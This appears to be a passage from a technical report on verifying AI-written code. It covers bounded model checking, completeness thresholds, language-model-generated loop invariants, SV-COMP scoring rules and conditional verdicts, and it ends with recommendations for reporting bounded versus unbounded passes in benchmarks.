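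Suppose direct checking finds a run in which the function returns 7 and the caller then fails. If Enforce succeeded at the same bound, 7 must satisfy the postcondition. Replace checks the caller against every result that satisfies the postcondition, including 7, so it finds the failure too.

A weak contract can cause false alarms but should not hide a bug. For example, if the postcondition allows any result from 0 to 100 but the function returns only even numbers, Replace may report a failure for 7, which the function never returns.

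Both methods can still miss faults that appear only beyond the bound.

Wang and colleagues proved the main steps in the proof assistant Lean, but combined them into the final claim with a pen-and-paper argument. The Lean model represents a function as a mapping between states. It does not include loops, C's memory or ESBMC's own code.

ESBMC's check for undeclared changes covers most global variables but not global pointers or *heap* memory, which a program allocates while it runs. Suppose a function changes a heap value from 1 to 0 without listing it, and its caller then divides by that value. Direct checking would find the division by zero, but Enforce can miss the undeclared change, and Replace would then check the caller with the old value of 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which affects real programs, and note that CBMC's check covers such memory because it monitors each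 write.

They also tested the claim on a small example with deliberate faults. Direct checking detected two of the faults, and the two-phase method detected the same two. This agrees with the claim, but two faults are little evidence for a whole implementation.

Many existing contracts are not useful substitutes for a function's code. Wang and colleagues counted 197 contracts in mlkem-native, of which 68 have no postcondition. Such a contract can still be used to check memory safety, but it gives the caller no information about the function's result.

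### One array length that settles all the others

A bounded check can also prove a result for every input size if a theorem shows that larger inputs add no new errors. The FormAI researchers' k-induction runs used a completeness threshold for the number of iterations. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs*, applied the idea to array lengths. They studied programs of this form, where s is the length of the array and L, R and Z are constants:

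```
for i = L to s - R:
    read a[i + Z]
```

For these programs, checking any one length s ≥ L + R is enough to establish memory safety for all lengths. The argument has three steps:

1. If s is less than L + R, the loop runs no iterations, so it cannot read outside the array.
2. Otherwise, the first read is at L + Z and the last at s − R + Z. The program is unsafe if the first index is negative or the last is at least s:

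```
L + Z < 0     or     s - R + Z >= s
```

3. Subtracting s from both sides of the second condition leaves Z ≥ R. Neither condition now depends on s, so all lengths from L + R upwards are safe or all are unsafe.

Three examples from the paper show why the threshold matters:

| L, R, Z | Threshold | Length 1 | Length 2 | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | Reads `a[2]` | Reads `a[2]` and `a[3]` | Unsafe |
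| 0, 2, 2 | 2 | No iterations | Reads `a[2]` | Unsafe |

In the last row, a check of lengths 0 and 1 passes with every unwinding assertion holding, because the loop never runs. Length 2 exposes the fault. (The paper prints the threshold as L − R in one later passage, but its own derivation gives L + R.)

In a second paper, *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023) extended the method to a bubble sort. They first removed the code that cannot affect whether the array accesses are safe, including the outer loop. They then worked out which array lengths could trigger each remaining error. For one choice of the program's constants, checking arrays of two elements proves that the sort never accesses memory outside the array, whatever its length, but does not prove that the output is sorted.

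If the program also processes a list, the list's length remains bounded, but the checker can use the time saved on the array to check longer lists. Reinhard and colleagues suggest checking two-element arrays and lists of up to 15 elements instead of arrays and lists of up to 10.

The method is narrow in scope so far. Reinhard and colleagues simplified the formulas by hand, and their programs neither allocate nor free memory. Their argument also treats indices as mathematical integers, as Bentley's proof of binary search did, so it does not rule out index overflow on a very long array. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) gives a fuller formalisation.

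The same kind of loop can have a different threshold when the buffer has a fixed size. The buffer in `fill` is always 16 bytes, so the function is unsafe exactly when n is above 16, and checking n = 17 is enough. A grader cannot apply one program's threshold to another without repeating the argument.

### Language models as authors of invariants

Completeness thresholds are available for few programs, so most unbounded proofs still need invariants. Only three of the 24 projects described earlier contain any. Language models could supply them more often.

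In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) tested how well two small models could replace missing loop invariants in 472 programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. To make training examples, they damaged correct invariants, for example by dropping a condition or shifting a limit by one, and kept the versions that Dafny rejected. They trained the models to recover the original invariant from the error message. They also trained them on examples with the invariant removed altogether.

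| Model | Programs verified before training | Programs verified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.3% | 53.6% |

These figures are for the models' answers before any rounds of correction. Both models are small enough to run on consumer hardware, so the results do not show how well the largest models perform. Even after training, each model failed to prove nearly half of the programs.

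A wrong invariant does not normally lead to a false proof, because the verifier checks it before relying on it. The counter that falls to 1 shows how different mistakes fail:

| Proposed invariant | On entry | After an arbitrary iteration | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 2 | Fails when x starts at 1 | Fails when x falls from 2 to 1 | Passes only because no state remains |
| x ≥ 0 | Holds | Holds | Fails, because x could be 0 |
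| x ≥ 1 | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The program is correct in all three rows, so a grader should not count a failed invariant as a bug in the code, just as it should not count a failed inductive step in k-induction as one. The result is inconclusive unless a separate check finds a real execution that violates the property.

Letting an AI system propose invariants is therefore less risky than letting it choose input limits, as long as it cannot change the property. King and Koutavas enforce this condition with a system that accepts only new invariants for the method under repair, inserts them into the original program and leaves the specification unchanged. Dafny also checks termination by default, but the researchers supplied the decreasing expressions, so the models did not have to find them.

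In the Hifitime study, an AI assistant also drafted the postconditions, and a researcher reviewed them. Delmas and colleagues report that Kani caught mistakes in three of the assistant's contracts. Two caused timeouts and one did not compile, so these cases don't show that Kani can detect a postcondition that is true but too weak. Kani would accept the postcondition "true" for any function that passes its other checks, so a person still has to judge whether each postcondition describes what the function should do.

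## Reporting bounded results beside unbounded proofs: competition rules and explicit conditions

A benchmark of AI-written code can produce an unbounded proof for one program, a complete pass on short inputs for another and a truncated pass for a third. Its publisher has to decide which of these count as passes. The organisers of SV-COMP, the annual Competition on Software Verification, settled a similar question for verification tools with a strict rule.

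### What a "true" answer claims

Every SV-COMP task pairs a program with a property, and the organisers know in advance whether the property holds. SV-COMP's 2024 *Call for Participation* defines three answers. "True" means no path through the program violates the property, and "false" means some path does. "Unknown" covers everything else, including crashes and timeouts.

A tool can answer "true" after a complete pass, but after only a truncated pass it should answer "unknown", because it has not examined the longer paths. SV-COMP's programs get their inputs from functions that may return any value of a given type. Any limit on those values is part of the program itself, so no separate harness can exclude inputs.

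The 2026 competition had 36,402 tasks in C and gave each run 15 minutes of processor time. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, list the scores, which have applied since 2021:

| Answer | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +2 | −32 |
| "False" | +1 | −16 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

A correct "true" earns more points than a correct "false" because the organisers expect proving correctness to be harder than finding errors. They made the penalties much larger than the rewards so that one correct answer cannot make up for a wrong one.

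For many tasks, SV-COMP requires a "true" answer to come with a *correctness witness*, a file of supporting facts such as loop invariants. The answer earns points only if a separate tool, called a validator, confirms the witness. FormAI's labels for passing programs had nothing comparable. Many checks of AI-written code concern memory safety, but SV-COMP does not require correctness witnesses for that property because the witness formats and validators cannot yet handle it.

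### How CBMC and ESBMC reach "true"

CBMC's 2014 entry departed from the strict meaning. Kroening and colleagues acknowledged that CBMC could not in general prove programs with unbounded loops correct, but they had it report "true" or "false" anyway, as a best effort. A script ran CBMC with bounds of 2, 6, 12, 17, 21 and 40 until time ran out. The developers chose these bounds by educated guess after trial runs and warned that some answers might be wrong.

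With a loop bound of 40, CBMC would find no errors in the version of `fill` that has a 64-byte buffer and no cap on `n`, and the script would output "true".

An early ESBMC entry tried k-induction first. If that failed, it ran a plain check with a bound of 6 and no unwinding assertions, so a pass did not cover longer runs. In 2026, ESBMC competed in its k-induction mode as ESBMC-kind. That mode proves a property only when the forward condition or the inductive step succeeds, so a truncated pass should never lead to "true". In ReachSafety, the largest group of tasks, ESBMC-kind gave no wrong answers. It also gave more correct answers than the winner, CPAchecker (9,729 against 8,418), but came second. Validators did not confirm 2,456 of its correct answers, so those scored no points.

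CBMC also ran in 2026, without a supporting team, and scored −2,932 in the ranking that counts only "false" answers. That score comes from false alarms rather than truncated passes, because a truncated pass can only produce a wrong "true".

### How sure a tool must be before it guesses

Suppose a tool has a truncated pass and considers answering "true" anyway. Let p be the probability that the program is correct. The guess pays off on average if:

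```
2p - 32(1 - p) > 0
           34p > 32
             p > 16/17, or about 94.1%
```

If the answer needs a witness, the expected reward becomes 2pc, where c is the chance that a validator confirms the witness when the program is correct. The penalty for a wrong answer stays the same, so the threshold rises to 16/(16 + c). That is 97.0% if c is one half and 99.4% if c is one tenth. C may well be low for a tool that is only guessing, because it has no invariant to give the validator.

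FormAI's trial runs suggest that a single iteration does not give enough confidence. Of the 538 sample programs that passed at k = 1 with the longest time limit, an estimated 42 or more failed under k-induction, so at most 496 (92.2%) can be correct. With 2 points for each correct "true" and −32 for each wrong one, answering "true" for all 538 would score at most 496 × 2 − 42 × 32 = −352 points. Answering "unknown" for all of them would score 0.

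With a larger bound, guessing "true" can gain points overall. When Kim and colleagues reran VERT on Rust translations with a bound of 14, they found no wrong translation among the 158 that passed, though they left one unresolved. Even if that one is wrong, answering "true" for all 158 would score 157 × 2 − 32 = 282 points, provided that no answer needed a witness. But each "true" would be a prediction based on how similar programs turned out, because the check establishes nothing beyond the bound.

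The publisher of an AI-code benchmark usually can't apply these penalties, because nobody knows in advance which programs are correct. The publisher can still use the competition's meaning of "true", but because the grader writes the harness, a complete pass on arrays of up to four elements would qualify as "true" even if the specification allows a million elements.

### Returning a condition with the verdict

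*Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) proposes that a verifier return a condition, such that the program satisfies the property as long as it stays in states where the condition holds. For a full proof, the condition is "true". A verifier that runs out of time can still return a condition that describes the part it finished.

One of their examples contains a long loop in one branch and an error in the other:

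```
x = 1
if (any value):
    while x < 10000:  x = x + 1
    assert x == 10000
else:
    x = 0
assert x != 0
```

A tool that follows every loop iteration may run out of time before it reaches the assertion on the last line, which fails after the `else` branch. A tool that stops following the loop after k iterations can move on and find the failure. If the assertion had held, the result would have been "safe" on condition that the program visits the loop entry at most k times. Beyer and colleagues note that many people reject bounded model checking as a verification method because a program with bugs can still pass. They argue that the result becomes sound once it includes the bound.

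For `fill`, the two kinds of pass lead to these conditions:

| | Truncated pass | Complete pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | 20 | 16 |
| Loop bound | 9 | 17 |
| Unwinding assertions | Off | On, and they hold |
| Condition | n ≤ 20, and i ≤ 8 at every loop test | n ≤ 16 |

Both conditions are correct. The truncated pass allows n = 17 but covers only the first nine iterations, so it does not reach the bad write.

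The condition has to include the cap. If the condition described the harness and `fill` together as one program, the complete pass would have the condition "true", and a reader would not see that n was capped at 16.

In a technical report with the same title, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) wrote conditions as formulas over the program's variables and its current location. The truncated pass would be:

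```
n <= 20  and  (location = loop test  implies  i <= 8)
```

The 2012 paper uses an *assumption automaton*, a graph that follows the program's steps and attaches an assumption to each one. For the truncated pass, the step into `fill` has the assumption n ≤ 20, and nine loop tests follow. If the loop ends at any of them, the graph moves to a state called T, where nothing remains to be checked on that path. The step to a tenth test has the assumption "false", because the checker explored nothing beyond it. For the complete pass, the graph goes straight to T after the assumption n ≤ 16.

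A second verifier can follow the same graph and abandon any path that reaches T. Given the truncated condition for `fill`, it would focus on calls with n above 20 and runs that reach a tenth loop test, where it could find the bad write.

Beyer and colleagues tested this on device drivers and hardware models by running one analysis for 100 seconds and then a second one. The pair solved 67 programs in about 24,000 seconds when the second analysis ran without the first one's condition, and 75 in about 14,000 seconds when it received the condition. However, passing the condition also made the pair fail on seven programs that it had otherwise solved, because the large condition graphs made more work for the second analysis. One condition had 397,349 states, so although another tool can use it, a person needs a shorter statement.

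Few tools exchange conditions so far. SoSy-Lab's *Combining Verifiers* names CPAchecker and Ultimate as examples of tools that support the format. *Reducer-Based Construction of Conditional Verifiers*, by Beyer, Jakobs and colleagues, states that most verifiers cannot take a condition as input. It proposes a *reducer*, which turns the unchecked part of a program into an ordinary program that any verifier can read. A grader using CBMC, Kani or ESBMC can write a short condition from the harness, the bounds and the status of the unwinding assertions.

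A weaker condition covers more, so Beyer and colleagues suggest using conditions to compare tools. This does not always give a ranking, because each condition may cover cases the other leaves out, and someone then has to decide which cases matter more. On `fill`, only the truncated pass covers the fourth iteration when n is 20, and only the complete pass covers the 13th iteration when n is 16.

### A result record for three invented programs

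The record for `fill` earlier fixed the settings of a run. A published result also needs the verdict, the property and the input sizes that the specification allows. The three programs below are invented, and so are their results:

| Field | `sort_scores` (invented) | `count_words` (invented) | `clear_buffer` (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes in the specification | Up to 1,000 numbers | Up to 10,000 characters | Any length |
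| Verdict | Complete pass | Truncated pass | Unbounded proof |
| Property | Valid memory accesses; output sorted, with the same numbers | Valid memory accesses | Valid memory accesses |
| Bound per loop | Outer 7, inner 7 | 20 | None, loop contract |
| Unwinding assertions | On, all hold | Off | None needed |
| Input cap | 6 numbers | 10,000 characters | None |
| Time limit | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
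| Tool | CBMC 6.8.0 | CBMC 6.8.0 | CBMC 6.8.0 |
| Condition | At most 6 numbers | At most 20 loop tests | True |

If the loop in `count_words` reads one character per iteration, a bound of 20 covers complete runs only for texts of up to 19 characters. A reader who sees only the cap might think the check covered every permitted text, because the cap matches the specification.

The property field should include the checker's assumptions about the environment. SV-COMP's rules assume that memory allocation never fails, but ESBMC's default does not, so a program with an unchecked `malloc` could count as correct in SV-COMP and fail in FormAI.

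The pass rate for the three programs depends on the counting rule:

| What counts as a pass | Programs that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | All three | 100% |
| Property holds on every run the harness allows | `sort_scores`, `clear_buffer` | 67% |
| Property holds for every size in the specification | `clear_buffer` | 33% |
| Output correct, at any size checked | `sort_scores` | 33% |
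| Output correct for every size in the specification | None | 0% |

The second rule applies SV-COMP's definition of "true" to the program together with its harness. Two other rules both give 33% but pass different programs. The first rule would also pass a program whose check timed out.

### The case for counting bounded passes

Counting only unbounded proofs would discard useful evidence from bounded checks, which are often quick to run and need no loop invariant. The median check in the 24 open-source projects took 0.62 seconds.

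A bounded check can also cover a property that an unbounded proof leaves out. The Kani paper's loop-contract proof for the greatest common divisor does not show that the result divides both inputs. A bounded check of that property should finish easily for 8-bit inputs, which have only 65,536 pairs. It would catch a function that always returns the correct answer plus 1, which would pass the unbounded proof.

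The main objection to counting bounded passes is that weaker checks can raise the pass rate. A grader can raise it by lowering the loop bound k if every program without a counterexample passes, or by lowering the input cap if only complete passes count. Bounded passes are therefore comparable only if the grader fixes the caps and bounds before seeing the programs and applies the same ones to every model's answer to a task.

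### One score, separate columns or a curve

A combined score needs a weight for each kind of pass. If an unbounded proof counts as 1, a complete pass as 0.5 and a truncated pass as 0.1, the three invented programs score 53%. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, they score 80%, and nothing in the checks favours either set of weights.

A combined score also lets correct results offset wrong ones. JBMC won SV-COMP's Java ranking in 2026 despite 13 wrong proofs, because its 1,033 solved tasks outweighed the penalties. That may be reasonable for choosing a tool, but correct results on other programs don't help someone who installs a faulty one that the tool wrongly passed.

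In 2026, SV-COMP added a ranking for "true" answers alone, alongside its existing ranking for "false" answers. The verifier Mopsa came third in the "true" ranking but scored only 1,442 in the "false" ranking, which Symbiotic won with 7,833. Beyer and Strejček say the two rankings measure different abilities, proving programs correct and finding bugs.

Reporting results in separate columns avoids the need for weights. VULBENCH-CPP and VERT already report their graders or stages separately, and Viverra gives each assertion its own status. A table for AI-written code could have a row for each property and a column for each kind of pass, plus columns for counterexamples and inconclusive results. But a company can quote whichever column makes its model look best. Naming the headline column before the results are in makes this harder.

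A curve of passes against k can show whether deeper checks still expose faults, but timeouts also lower it. In FormAI's trial runs with a one-second limit, passes fell as k rose, mostly because more checks ran out of time. The plot therefore needs separate lines for counterexamples and inconclusive results. Deeper checks may still find faults after a flat stretch. With n capped at 20, `fill` gives no counterexample until k reaches 17.

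The same k can also cover every run of a short binary search but almost no runs of a program that reads 100,000 numbers. Plotting passes against input size, with every loop unrolled far enough for that size, would make the programs easier to compare. The checks would take more computing time, because the grader would have to run each program several times.

Separate columns are the best of these choices for a published benchmark. The headline figure should include only results that cover every input size in the specification, and the bounded results should appear beside it with their conditions. For the invented programs, the summary could read: "One of three programs makes no invalid memory access at any permitted size. A second makes none on inputs of up to 6 numbers, and sorts those inputs correctly. For the third, the checker found no invalid access within 20 loop tests and did not check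 longer runs."
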